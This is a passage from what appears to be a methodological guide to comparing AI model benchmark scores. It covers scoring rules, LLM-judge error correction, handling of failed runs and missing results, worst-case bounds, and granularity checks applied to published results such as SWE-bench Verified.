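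| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the strict reading | 62.8 | 64.6 | 60.7 |
| Format failures | 6.3 | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| Correct on the loose reading | 69.1 | 69.8 | 69.8 |

Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on the strict reading and 0.04 points lower on the loose one. Compared with GPT-5.4, it scored 2.0 points lower on the strict reading and 0.7 points higher on the loose one.

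The right reading depends on what the answer is for. If another program uses it, a misplaced symbol that a person would hardly notice can be as bad as a wrong answer, which is why Xu and Wu use the strict reading as their main one. On the other two benchmarks, which cover graduate-level knowledge and olympiad mathematics, format failures never exceeded 1.5% of responses, so the choice matters mainly where format is part of the task.

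Scoring is also a problem in mathematics, because the same answer can be written in many forms. A scoring program needs a rule to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, and no set of rules covers every case. In Yang and Hou's study, DeepSeek scored 7.9 points below Qwen on MATH under the program's rules. They then gave answers that the program had marked wrong to a panel of three language models, and accepted an answer only if all three marked it correct. After this check, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead.

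They warn that the panel checked 70 of DeepSeek's 75 failures but only 24 of Qwen's 77, so the reversal reflects both the new scoring and the choice of what to rescore. But the uneven checking can't explain much of the reversal, because 49 of the 53 Qwen failures that the panel did not see had hit the token limit and contained no answer to check. The other four could add at most 0.9 points to Qwen's score. The token limit is a better reason to distrust DeepSeek's new lead. If 60% of each model's cut-off responses had ended in a right answer, the lead would have been about 1.4 points.

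The panel also looked only at answers marked wrong, so rechecking could raise a score but never lower it. An evaluator who rechecks by hand should include some answers that the program marked right.

### What a judge's errors do to the gap

Evaluators use a language model as a judge for answers that no rule can compare, such as explanations or long formulas. The judge is given the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response is right. *ATLAS* reports errors by one of its judges, Qwen3-235B-A22B. The judge rejected "2n ln n" because the reference answer was "2n log n", although the two mean the same in that context. It rejected "yes, no" as contradictory when the question had two parts, and 160 newtons when the reference was 159.4, although the difference was well within the permitted error.

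The Qwen judge was stricter with some models than with others. Its score for o3 was 5.3 points lower than that of a second judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and its score for Grok 4 was 2.2 points lower. As a result, o3 led Grok 4 by 2.7 points with GPT-OSS-120B as judge but trailed by 0.4 with the Qwen judge.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the exact size of such a shift. Let p be a model's true accuracy, β the share of its right answers that the judge rejects, and α the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts. The judge then changes the model's score by

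b = α(1 − p) − βp,

and it changes the gap between A and B by b for A minus b for B.

Suppose that the judge wrongly rejects 3% of A's right answers and 1% of B's, and never accepts a wrong one. A loses 0.03 × 71, or 2.1 points, and B loses 0.01 × 62, or 0.6 points. The nine-point gap shrinks by 1.5 points to 7.5. Other error rates give these results on average:

| Judge's errors | A | B | Gap, in points |
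|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 62.0 | 9.0 |
| Rejects 3% of A's right answers, 1% of B's | 68.9 | 61.4 | 7.5 |
| Rejects 1% of A's right answers, 3% of B's | 70.3 | 60.1 | 10.2 |
| Rejects 3% of both models' right answers | 68.9 | 60.1 | 8.7 |
| Rejects 3% and 1%, and accepts 5% of B's 28 wrong answers | 68.9 | 62.8 | 6.1 |

Equal error rates also change the gap, because the better model has more right answers that can be marked wrong. The last row uses B's 28 wrong answers instead of 1 − p, because refusals and failed runs contain no answer for the judge to accept.

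On a hundred questions, a 1.5-point shift from the judge's error is small next to a confidence interval that extends nine points to either side. But the interval doesn't account for that shift, and adding questions doesn't reduce it, even though 870 questions would narrow the interval to less than four points on either side.

A judge with high overall accuracy can still distort the gap between two models. Crayton compared six ways of prompting models about invented films, cities and scientists. Across all prompts, the automatic scorer had an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, of 0.916 out of 1. Yet its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% for one prompt to 33.3% for another. For one pair of prompts, the scorer found a difference of 9.3 points, while the reference rater found 2.3. The reference rater was itself a language model, so this shows a disagreement between two scorers,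 not an error against human judgement. The formula works the same way for two models as for two prompts.

### Auditing the judge and correcting the gap

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the score is easy to repair. Let q be the share of responses that the judge accepts and s the share of right answers that it accepts, which is 1 − β. The true accuracy is then

p = (q − α)/(s − α).

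For A, with q = 0.689, s = 0.97 and α = 0, this gives 0.71 again. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds confidence intervals for this formula that include the uncertainty in s and α, which the evaluator must estimate from responses that humans have also graded. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) adds that judging more responses makes q more precise, but not s or α. Crayton tried the correction with 48 reference-graded responses per prompt, and the 95% interval for one difference ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points, too wide to be useful.

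Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents a software package, evalstats, that corrects the comparison directly, using a method called prediction-powered inference. For two models on one draw, the procedure is:

1. Finish adjusting the judge's prompt on other questions. Adjusting it on the questions in the audit would make the judge look better than it is.
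2. Pick questions for human grading at random from the draw. Arawjo recommends at least 30, and evalstats reports nothing below 15.
3. Have people grade both models' responses to each of these questions, without knowing which model wrote them.
4. Compute the gap on these questions from the human grades and from the judge's grades, and subtract the second from the first.
5. Add the result to the judge's gap on all questions, and compute an interval that includes the uncertainty of the correction.

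The package also gives the judge less weight if it agrees poorly with the human graders. Suppose the true gap is nine points and the judge scores A at 69 and B at 61, a gap of eight. On 30 random questions, the human graders find 22 right answers from A and 19 from B, and the judge finds 21 and 19. The human gap is 10.0 points and the judge's is 6.7, so the corrected gap is 8 + (10.0 − 6.7), or 11.3 points. One judge error among the 30 questions moved the estimate by 3.3 points, so the interval has to include the correction's uncertainty.

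Arawjo measures what the judge contributes by the number of human-graded questions that would be equally informative,

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

where n is the number of questions that people graded, N is the number that the judge graded, and ρ is the correlation between human and judge results. For a paired comparison, those results are the differences between A and B on each question. If the judge rejects 3% of A's right answers and 1% of B's, ρ² is about 0.89, and 30 human-graded questions out of 100 are worth about 79. If ρ² is 0.4, the lowest value Arawjo considers worthwhile, they are worth about 42. Below 0.2 the judge adds almost nothing, and the evaluator should use the human grades alone.

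The correction is needed even when the judge agrees well with human graders. In one of Arawjo's simulations with right-or-wrong scores, the two had a kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but tests on the judge's scores still raised false alarms about 37% of the time instead of 5%. Arawjo also tried the correction on 860 essays by students learning English. A test for a difference between four essay topics gave a p-value of 0.0002 on the average of six judges' scores and 0.47 on trained human raters' scores for all the essays. With human grades for 30 essays per topic, the corrected p-value was 0.31.

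An imperfect judge can also agree perfectly with the human grades in the audit by chance. With the 3% and 1% error rates, about 43% of random sets of 30 questions contain no judge error, and the method would then treat the judge as perfect. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per model to the human-graded set, one where the judge wrongly accepts an answer and another where it wrongly rejects an answer. This resembles Agresti and Coull's shortcut for a single score.

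Arawjo recommends mixing human and model grading only when there are too many responses for people to grade. For A and B, an audit of 30 questions takes 60 human grades and a complete check takes 200, minus the refusals and failed runs. If the answers are short, grading them all by hand is better because it removes the judge's error instead of estimating it.

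## Handling failed runs and missing results

B's four failed runs have counted as wrong answers so far, although B gave no gradable answer. A got three of those four items right. Depending on how the failed runs are treated, A's nine-point lead can change by up to four points. Counting them as wrong is fair if B caused the failures, for example by working on a hard problem until time ran out, but unfair if the evaluator's account had run out of credit.

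### What caused the failure

Some failures come from the testing set-up, such as an exhausted quota, an expired access key, a server error at the company hosting the model, or a crash in the evaluator's program. Others come from the model, which may reach the time limit while still reasoning, exceed the output limit, or, as an agent, run a command that crashes the test environment.

Failures caused by the evaluators' setup can look the same in the results as failures caused by the model. *MANGO Arena* (2026) simulates a supply chain in which language models place orders. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed, as did 8 calls to a model called Luna. The simulation treated every failed call as an order of zero and logged a rule violation. Luna's failures were the evaluators' fault, because their program exceeded the account's limit of 20 requests per minute, and they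 disappeared once the program kept to it. DeepSeek still had seven failures in the second round. In each, the model had spent exactly 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text, a weakness that users would also run into.

A fault in the set-up can also be scored as a wrong answer. During the experiments in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), the vision service went offline, and the grader marked the agent as failing when it correctly reported this. The researchers now treat every episode with a connection error to that service as inconclusive, whatever its outcome. Repeating only the failed episodes would raise the agent's score by giving it a second chance at them.

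Timeouts are the hardest failures to classify, because the time a task takes depends on the model, on how busy the provider's servers are, and on the harness, the software that runs a model as an agent. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that more than half of all failed trials ended in a timeout. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. Extending the limit to as much as 32 times the original closed most of that gap, so many of the timeouts had reflected speed more than ability. For most models, few timeouts remained at the longest limit, so the tasks still unsolved were mostly ones the agents couldn't do.

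### Re-run, exclude or count as wrong

In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) tested 42 model set-ups on 31 tasks that involve writing input for particle physics software. They repeated any call that ended in a quota error, a server error, a timeout or a crash of the test program, but counted an unusable answer from a completed call as a failure. They included a model in the results only if it had a valid record for every task. When a provider rejected four calls to the model Sarvam-105B without generating any output, they sent the same prompts again with the same settings. Repeating a call is right when the fault is in the test set-up, because the model did not cause the fault and the repeat gives it the one attempt it should have had. The robot researchers adopted the same rule after their first run counted 30 episodes as failures because the connection to the model broke.

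Re-running becomes too generous when the model caused the failure. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on personal computers, re-runs items that end in an empty answer, unreadable output or a timeout, but never those answered wrongly. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on one item, wrong 30% of the time and returns nothing 40% of the time. Re-running until it answers raises its chance of a point from 30% to 50%. This is reasonable if users would also try again, provided the evaluator counts the cost of the extra attempts.

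Excluding failed runs is simple and does little harm when few runs fail. Epstein excludes every call that returned nothing, including calls that ran out of time, and lists them separately. No published model was missing more than 2 of 137 questions, so the exclusions could move a score by 1.5 points at most. Epstein left out Qwen 3.8 27B because 67 of its 284 replies were empty and any score would have been based on a "biased subset" of the questions.

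The risk is much greater in *POLAR* (2026), which tests safeguards for agents on simulated customer service tasks and averages only the runs that finished. In one setting, 81 of 150 runs without a safeguard ended in an error, as did 87 of 150 with a safeguard called SAGA. This leaves 69 runs to compare with 63, and the two sets may not cover the same tasks. The paper warns that the failures may bias its results.

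As with faulty questions, the evaluator should drop a task that can't be run for any model. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, O'Connor (2026) ran every model on the same 32 tasks drawn from SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks. O'Connor dropped one task because its container (the isolated software environment in which the agent works) failed to build for every model, which left 31. Timeouts and other run errors stayed in the denominator as failures, so a model couldn't gain from them.

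Xun and colleagues go further and count every item without a usable answer as wrong, including items lost to errors in the software that runs the model and results they could not recover from backups. The usual argument for a fixed denominator applies to timeouts but not to random crashes in the evaluator's software, because no model can use those to raise its score. A model with 70% accuracy that loses ten of its hundred items to an outage would score about 63% under this rule, and the seven-point drop would have nothing to do with the model's ability.

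The cause therefore decides the policy:

| Cause | Policy |
|---|---|
| Quota, server error, expired key or crash of the evaluator's software | Re-run the item with the same settings |
| Item that is broken for every model | Remove it for every model |
| Model reaches a time or output limit, or crashes the environment | Count as wrong, and publish the limit |
| Cause unknown, and no re-run possible | Publish worst-case bounds |

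Refusals and responses cut short by a token limit have their own rules. An agent that times out may already have finished the work. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that 11.8% of the timed-out trials passed when the tests ran on the state the agent had left behind. Evaluators should grade that state before recording a failure.

As with token limits, the remedy for frequent timeouts is to raise the limit for every model. The Terminal-Bench maintainers did this for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time and computing power than usual, looked for a setting at which the limits no longer affected scores, and gave every task eight hours. The strongest models now rarely or never time out, and most of the remaining errors are refusals and outputs that exceeded the token limit.

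### Why results are rarely missing at random

Excluding failed runs gives the right score, on average, if the missing items are like a random draw from all the items. Let m be the share of items that are missing, p the model's accuracy on the items it completed, and q the accuracy it would have had on the missing ones. Dropping the missing items makes the score too high by

m × (p − q),

and counting them as wrong makes it too low by

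m × q.

Let p be a model's accuracy on the runs that finished, and q the accuracy it would have had on the runs that failed. Dropping the failed runs gives the exact accuracy if q equals p, and counting them as wrong gives it if q is zero. Counting them as wrong gives the closer estimate whenever q is less than half of p.

Timeouts lower q because models usually spend longer on problems they find hard. Faults that occur at random can have the same effect. Suppose half of an agent benchmark's tasks are easy, and the agent makes 10 model calls on each and solves 90% of them. The other half are hard, and it makes 60 calls on each and solves 30%. The agent's true accuracy is 60%. If every call has a 1% chance of a network error that ends the run, about 90% of the easy runs finish but only 55% of the hard ones do. Accuracy on the finished runs is 67%, seven points too high, and counting the lost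 runs as wrong gives 49%. Re-running the lost tasks until they finish gives 60%.

Provider outages last minutes or hours, so they remove the results of items that ran one after another. If the evaluator runs the items in the order of the benchmark file, the lost items may all come from one subject. Running the items in the random order of the draw avoids this, and alternating between models keeps an outage from affecting only one of them.

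### Puzzling-Bench

Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PUZZLING-BENCH*, measured how much missing results can inflate a score. The benchmark has 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post riddles, ciphers and logic problems, and each puzzle has an answer that its author accepted. The main comparison tested nine models on the same 255 text-only puzzles. These were 200 drawn at random and all 56 suitable puzzles posted since May 2026, with one puzzle in both groups. A program checked each response for an exact match with the reference answer, and a language model judged the rest.

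Every call had a limit of 600 seconds. Sharma and colleagues retried failed calls, and they call a result that was still missing an errored row. They publish the number of errored rows for each model but leave those rows out of the accuracy. Scoring errored rows as wrong instead gives the last column of this table:

| Model | Errored rows | Right, of rows completed | Published accuracy | Errored rows as wrong |
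|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 187 of 250 | 74.8% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 168 of 254 | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 | 146 of 232 | 62.9% | 57.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 26 | 139 of 229 | 60.7% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 153 of 255 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 120 of 235 | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 119 of 239 | 49.8% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 122 of 255 | 47.8% | 47.8% |
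| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 72 of 254 | 28.3% | 28.2% |

Kimi K3 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.7 points in the published results but trails it by 5.5 points when errored rows count as wrong. That scoring change also puts GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and moves Claude Sonnet 5.5 from eighth place to sixth. The standard error of a gap between two such models on 255 puzzles is about three points, so neither ordering of Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol is statistically secure, but the scoring change shifts their gap by 6.2 points.

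The puzzles with missing results were harder than the rest. At least one of the nine models had an errored row on 62 of the 255 puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no errored rows, solved 22 of those 62 (35%) and 131 of the other 193 (68%). The models also tended to have errors on the same puzzles, since the 92 errored rows would have touched about 80 different puzzles if they had fallen at random. Models that wrote long replies lost the most rows. Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 7,000 to 8,000 tokens per puzzle and lost 16 to 23 rows each, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged about 1,500 and lost five and zero rows, respectively.

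The most direct evidence comes from re-runs. Sharma and colleagues recovered 12 missing results for Kimi K3 and 26 for Grok 4.7 by re-running those puzzles. Adding these results lowered Kimi K3's accuracy from 65.0% to 62.9% and Grok 4.7's from 55.0% to 50.6%. (These figures use an earlier set of reference answers, so they differ slightly from the table.) The percentages imply that Kimi K3 got 3 of its 12 recovered puzzles right and Grok 4.7 got 4 of 26, far below their accuracy on the puzzles they had completed the first time.

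If Kimi K3 would also solve a quarter of the 26 puzzles still missing, its accuracy on all 255 would be about 57%. Leaving out the 26 would overstate that accuracy by 3.6 points, and counting them as wrong would understate it by 2.5. The true figure may be a little below 57%, because the puzzles that failed again on the re-run are probably harder than those that completed.

### Worst-case bounds

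An evaluator who can't recover the missing results can still calculate worst-case bounds on their effect. Scoring every missing item as wrong gives the lowest accuracy the model could have had on the full draw, and scoring every one as right gives the highest. For the gap between two models, the lower bound counts the leader's missing items as wrong and the other model's as right, and the upper bound does the reverse.

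B's score is 62 if all four of its failed runs are counted as wrong and 66 if all are counted as right. A has no failed runs, so its lead is between 5 and 9 points. If refusals are also treated as missing, A has two non-answers and B has ten. B leads by 72 to 71 if A's non-answers are counted as wrong and B's as right, and A leads by 73 to 62 if the reverse is assumed. A's lead is therefore between −1 and 11 points.

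The width of the range is the share of items missing for A plus the share missing for B, which is 4 points in the first case and 12 in the second, so adding questions won't narrow it if the failure rate stays the same. In the *POLAR* setting with 81 and 87 errors in 150 runs, the bounds on the difference would be 112 points apart if each run scores zero or one. Even a few missing results can make the bounds as wide as the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure difficulties. The bounds on each of those scores are therefore 4.6 points apart.

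The bounds don't include sampling error. To add it, the evaluator computes the paired confidence interval at each extreme and takes the lowest and highest ends:

| Non-answers in question | Lowest gap, with 95% interval | Highest gap, with 95% interval | Combined range |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's four failed runs | 5 (−3.9 to 13.9) | 9 (−0.2 to 18.2) | −3.9 to 18.2 |
| All twelve non-answers | −1 (−9.5 to 7.5) | 11 (1.4 to 20.6) | −9.5 to 20.6 |

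At the upper extreme, the interval excludes zero and A appears to be the better model. Like the nine-point gap, the gap there can't establish that A is better. It depends on A getting both of its refused items right and B getting all ten of its non-answers wrong.

Dropping the non-answers hides this uncertainty. If the evaluator drops each model's own non-answers, A has 71 of 98 right and B has 62 of 90, a gap of 3.6 points. If the evaluator keeps only the 88 items that both models answered, A has 64 right and B has 62, a gap of 2.3 points. On those 88 items, A alone is right on 9 and B alone on 7, and the mid-p value is 0.63. Both gaps are much smaller than nine points because A got 7 of B's 10 unanswered items right, and dropping those items removes that advantage. Neither gap is a neutral estimate, because both rely on the assumption that B would have done about as well on the missing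 items as on the rest.

Bounds are often too wide to settle a comparison, but it can help to calculate how many of the missing items the trailing model would need to get right to catch up. Kimi K3 would need 14 of its 26 missing puzzles (54%) to draw level with GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 3 of the 12 puzzles that Sharma and colleagues recovered, so it is unlikely to lead on the full set. GPT-6.1 Sol stays first however the missing rows are scored, because its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is between 7.1 and 9.4 points.

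### Deciding whether failures are harmless

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how often models take actions that their users would disapprove of. It had more than 600,000 samples from 23 models, and about 6% of the samples failed to complete. The researchers point out that failures bias a result only if they remove one kind of outcome more often than another. This could happen if a particular action by the model crashed the environment, if long outputs made calls more likely to fail, or if faults struck at random and long runs, which are more exposed to them, tended to end differently from short ones.

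Järviniemi and colleagues searched the error messages and found that over 95% of the failures came from outside the test environment, for example from fetching the access key. Manual inspection suggested that the failures came in bursts, with every new run failing for a short time. They concluded that most failures had occurred before the model produced any output, so its behaviour couldn't have influenced which samples were missing.

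Their reasoning carries over to an accuracy comparison, with a check on difficulty added:

1. **Causes.** Read the error message of every failed run, which is feasible on a hundred items. Quota, login and server errors point to the set-up. Timeouts, empty replies and outputs that end exactly at a limit point to the model.
2. **Timing.** Plot the failures by clock time. A burst that hits every model and then stops suggests an outage, while failures spread evenly over the run suggest a link with the items. Also check whether the model had begun to respond, since a fault before the first word can't depend on the answer.
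3. **Difficulty.** Compare how other models did on the failed items and on the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol's 35% against 68% is the kind of difference that rules out harmless failures.
4. **Re-runs.** Run the failed items again under the same settings and compare their accuracy with that of the completed items. Sharma and colleagues regenerated 266 of Claude Haiku 4.5's results after a login failure in a larger run. The new results scored 25.2% and the original ones 25.5%, as one would expect if the fault had nothing to do with the puzzles.

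The difficulty and re-run checks reveal little when there are only a few failures. Model A got three of B's four failed items right, or 75%, compared with 71% of the other 96, so there is no sign that the failed items were hard. But even if A had only a 40% chance on each, it would still get at least three right about 18% of the time. With four failures, the error messages and clock times have to be the main evidence.

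If B's log shows four server errors within ten minutes, all before B had written anything, the evaluator should re-run those four items. On the items that both models answered, B was right on 86% of those that A got right and 29% of those that A got wrong, so B would probably get about three of the four right, and A's lead would shrink to about six points. If the log shows that B was still reasoning when it reached the time limit on all four items, they should still count as wrong, and the nine-point gap is a result for that time limit.

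## Finding and disclosing what a score leaves out

Many readers of a comparison have only the published table, which may not show that B refused six questions and lost four more to failed runs. Suppose the evaluator left each model's non-answers out of its own score and published 72.4% for A and 68.9% for B, labelled "100 random questions". The label can't be right, because accuracy on 100 questions is always a whole-number percentage.

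### The granularity check

A single run on a hundred items, each scored right or wrong, can give only whole percentages, because every item is worth one point. Psychologists use the same reasoning to find errors in published averages. They call it the GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means. For B's score, it works like this:

1. Undo the rounding. A published 68.9% stands for anything from 68.85% to 68.95%.
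2. Multiply both ends by the stated number of items. With 100 items, B would need between 68.85 and 68.95 right answers, and that range contains no whole number.
3. Try smaller numbers of items. Up to 100, only 45, 61, 74 and 90 fit.
4. Choose the most plausible. An evaluator who drew 100 items and lost some of them probably scored 90, so B got 62 of 90 right and ten items are missing.
5. Check the other models in the table. A's 72.4% fits 29, 58, 76, 87 or 98 items. B's list contains none of these, so the evaluator can't have scored both models on the same items.

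Some omissions pass the check by chance. If the evaluator had dropped B's six refusals but counted its four failed runs as wrong, B would have scored 62 of 94, which rounds to 66.0% and looks like 66 of 100. With one decimal place, about one in ten wrong figures passes for a set of 100 items, half pass for 500, and all pass for 1,000 or more. A second decimal place makes the check about ten times as strict, and reporting 65.96% would have exposed the missing refusals.

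The check works best when the publisher also gives a count of solved tasks. In July 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) reported that three models tied at 34.7% on its coding benchmark Senior SWE-Bench, each solving 33 tasks. Solving 33 tasks gives 34.7% only if 95 tasks were scored. Snorkel AI also disclosed that 13 tasks were solved by all three models and 55 by at least one. On average, there are therefore 28 tasks that one model in a pair solved and the other didn't, so the paired interval around their gap of zero extends about 11 points to either side.

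Machine-learning researchers have automated this kind of check. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes mlscorecheck, a free software package that checks the published scores of programs that sort items into two classes. It tests whether any set of whole-number counts could have produced all the scores at once. An earlier version of the method worked out how many pixels researchers had counted when they tested programs that trace blood vessels in images of the retina. After applying a refined version to more than 100 papers, Fazekas and Kovács concluded that most of the rankings rested on figures that readers can't compare directly, even though the papers used the same test images.

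### When a correct score fails the check

A failed check proves that either the score or the assumed set-up is wrong, as Fazekas and Kovács stress, but it doesn't prove that anyone dropped items. There are four common innocent explanations:

- **Several runs.** The average of five runs on 100 items can be any multiple of 0.2 points, and the average of ten runs can be any figure with one decimal place. The June score of 93.18% for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond lies exactly halfway between 184 and 185 right answers out of 198, which suggests an average over an even number of runs.
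- **Weights and partial credit.** An average of subject scores has no single denominator. Chance credit for refusals gives A 71.2% and B 62.6%, although all 100 items count for both.
- **Rounding down.** Some authors cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. Fazekas and Kovács allow for this by widening the range in the first step to a full unit of the last digit on either side.
- **A typing error.**

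The reader should ask the publisher how many items each model was scored on, which items are missing, how many times each model was run, and how refusals, unreadable answers and failed runs were counted. Per-item results would answer most of these questions. If the publisher doesn't reply, the reader can still compute worst-case bounds from the likely number of missing items.

### The missing tasks in SWE-bench Verified

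OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025) reported that GPT‑5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 69.1% for o3. In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that it had omitted 23 of the 500 tasks because they could not run on its infrastructure, and it listed them by name.

The score of 74.9% fails the granularity check for 500 tasks and also for the remaining 477, where 357 solved tasks would give 74.8% and 358 would give 75.1%. The likely explanation is in the GPT-5 system card, the safety report that accompanied the launch, where OpenAI describes averaging four tries per task over a fixed subset of 477 tasks. That makes 1,908 attempts, and 1,429 or 1,430 successes would round to 74.9%. This explanation is probable but not certain, because the card's runs used a higher verbosity setting than the launch post's.

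GPT-5 solved the equivalent of 357.3 tasks. Its score on the full benchmark would have been 71.5% if it had failed all 23 omitted tasks and 76.1% if it had solved them all. Two days before the GPT-5 launch, *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) had reported 74.5% on all 500 tasks, which is within that range. GPT-5 would have needed to solve about two thirds of the omitted tasks to match that score. If it did as well on them as on the others, it would lead by 0.4 points, or two tasks. By Wang's rule, the standard error of the gap between two such models is about 1.9 points with one run each, so the two scores can't show which model is better even if omitting the tasks didn't bias the comparison.

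Anthropic's 74.5% also fails the check, since it would mean 372.5 tasks. The announcement doesn't give the number of runs, but it does state that its benchmark figures are the highest achieved with or without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Picking the better of two settings after seeing the scores tends to inflate the result slightly.

The omitted tasks probably mattered less than the other differences between test set-ups. Vals AI later ran GPT-5 on all 500 tasks with a minimal harness and the provider's default settings, and its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists the score as 69.0%. Even if GPT-5 had failed every omitted task, at least 2.5 points of the difference from OpenAI's 74.9% would have another cause, such as the harness, the reasoning effort or run-to-run noise. The benchmark's developers also ran GPT-5 in August 2025, at medium reasoning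 effort, and SWE-bench (2025) placed it level with Claude Sonnet 4 and behind Claude Opus 4. They attributed OpenAI's score to a system called Agentless, whereas the system card describes a tool-using set-up built by OpenAI. If the benchmark's developers can misidentify a set-up, most readers are unlikely to identify it correctly without clear documentation.

### Who else omitted tasks

*SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI on its own runs of the benchmark, describes such omissions as fairly common. Typical faults are tests that need network access and project versions that conflict with the software listed for the task. More recently, *ORACLE-SWE* (2026), a study of what information helps coding agents, kept 459 tasks after filtering. The last column of the table gives the width of the worst-case bounds on a model's score.

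| Evaluation | Tasks used | Tasks omitted | Width of the bounds, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 4.6 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 489 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic, later models | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Epoch AI | 484 | 16 | 3.2 |
| *ORACLE-SWE* | 459 | 41 | 8.2 |

Anthropic's later models have a complete score because the company repaired the faulty tasks instead of leaving them out.

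Epoch AI argues that its own omissions hardly matter. At least one run on a public leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 tasks, so those 11 aren't impossible. Epoch AI also recalculated GPT-5 Mini's score on that leaderboard and gives 59.9% for all 500 tasks and 59.8% without the 16. No whole number of solved tasks in a single run produces either figure, but the two were probably swapped, since 299 of 500 is 59.8% and 290 of 484 is 59.9%. If so, GPT-5 Mini solved 9 of the 16 omitted tasks (56%), close to its rate on the rest, and Epoch AI's conclusion stands.

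### What became of the benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, for reasons that have little to do with missing tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is 82 tasks:

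- 49 had tests that demanded specific implementation details, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned.
- 26 had tests for features that the description left out.
- 7 had other faults.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks, so the models had probably seen those tasks in training. It now recommends SWE-bench Pro, which also showed contamination, though less often. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the center's dashboard would also track SWE-bench Pro, using the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

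Scores on the old benchmark kept rising. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on Vals AI's leaderboard, leaving only 15 tasks unsolved. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. If the tests were still the ones OpenAI audited, Opus 5 passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. It may have passed some of them by guessing better what the hidden tests required, but it likely also memorized published fixes. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Counting every task in the denominator therefore doesn't guarantee that a score measures skill.

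### How often evaluators disclose these things

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences, dating from 2018 to 2024. Only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Practice may have improved since 2024.

Researchers report refusals and failures even less often than intervals, at least in one field where both have been counted. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) examined 29 papers that tested language models on screening, the step in a literature review where researchers decide which studies to include. Seven papers gave some measure of uncertainty, and seven gave the full counts of right and wrong decisions. Only three reported how often a model returned no valid answer. The sample is small and partly a convenience sample,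 but there was no obvious reason to expect fewer such failures in the other 26 papers.

One of these papers calculated accuracy over different numbers of abstracts for different models. Its counts for the same set of abstracts add up to 4,496 for two models and 4,501 for two others, because the researchers had dropped abstracts that a model failed to classify. Five abstracts in 4,501 hardly affect accuracy, but readers can see that only because the paper published its full counts.

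Evidence on model announcements comes from smaller samples. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked the reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI o3 against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological risk tests. All three reports included a version of the same virology test, but only Gemini's gave labelled confidence intervals for it. Gemini's report left out the human baseline scores that the other two included. The standard has seven criteria that none of the reports met.

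OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5 names every SWE-bench task it omitted, but its tables give 29 rows of scores for up to eight models without an interval or a number of runs. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay on inconsistent evaluation reporting, notes that Anthropic has alternated between averaging 5 and 10 trials for GPQA. It also finds that most of the SWE-bench Verified scores in a comparison table in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 are not comparable with each other.

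### What reporting guidelines ask for

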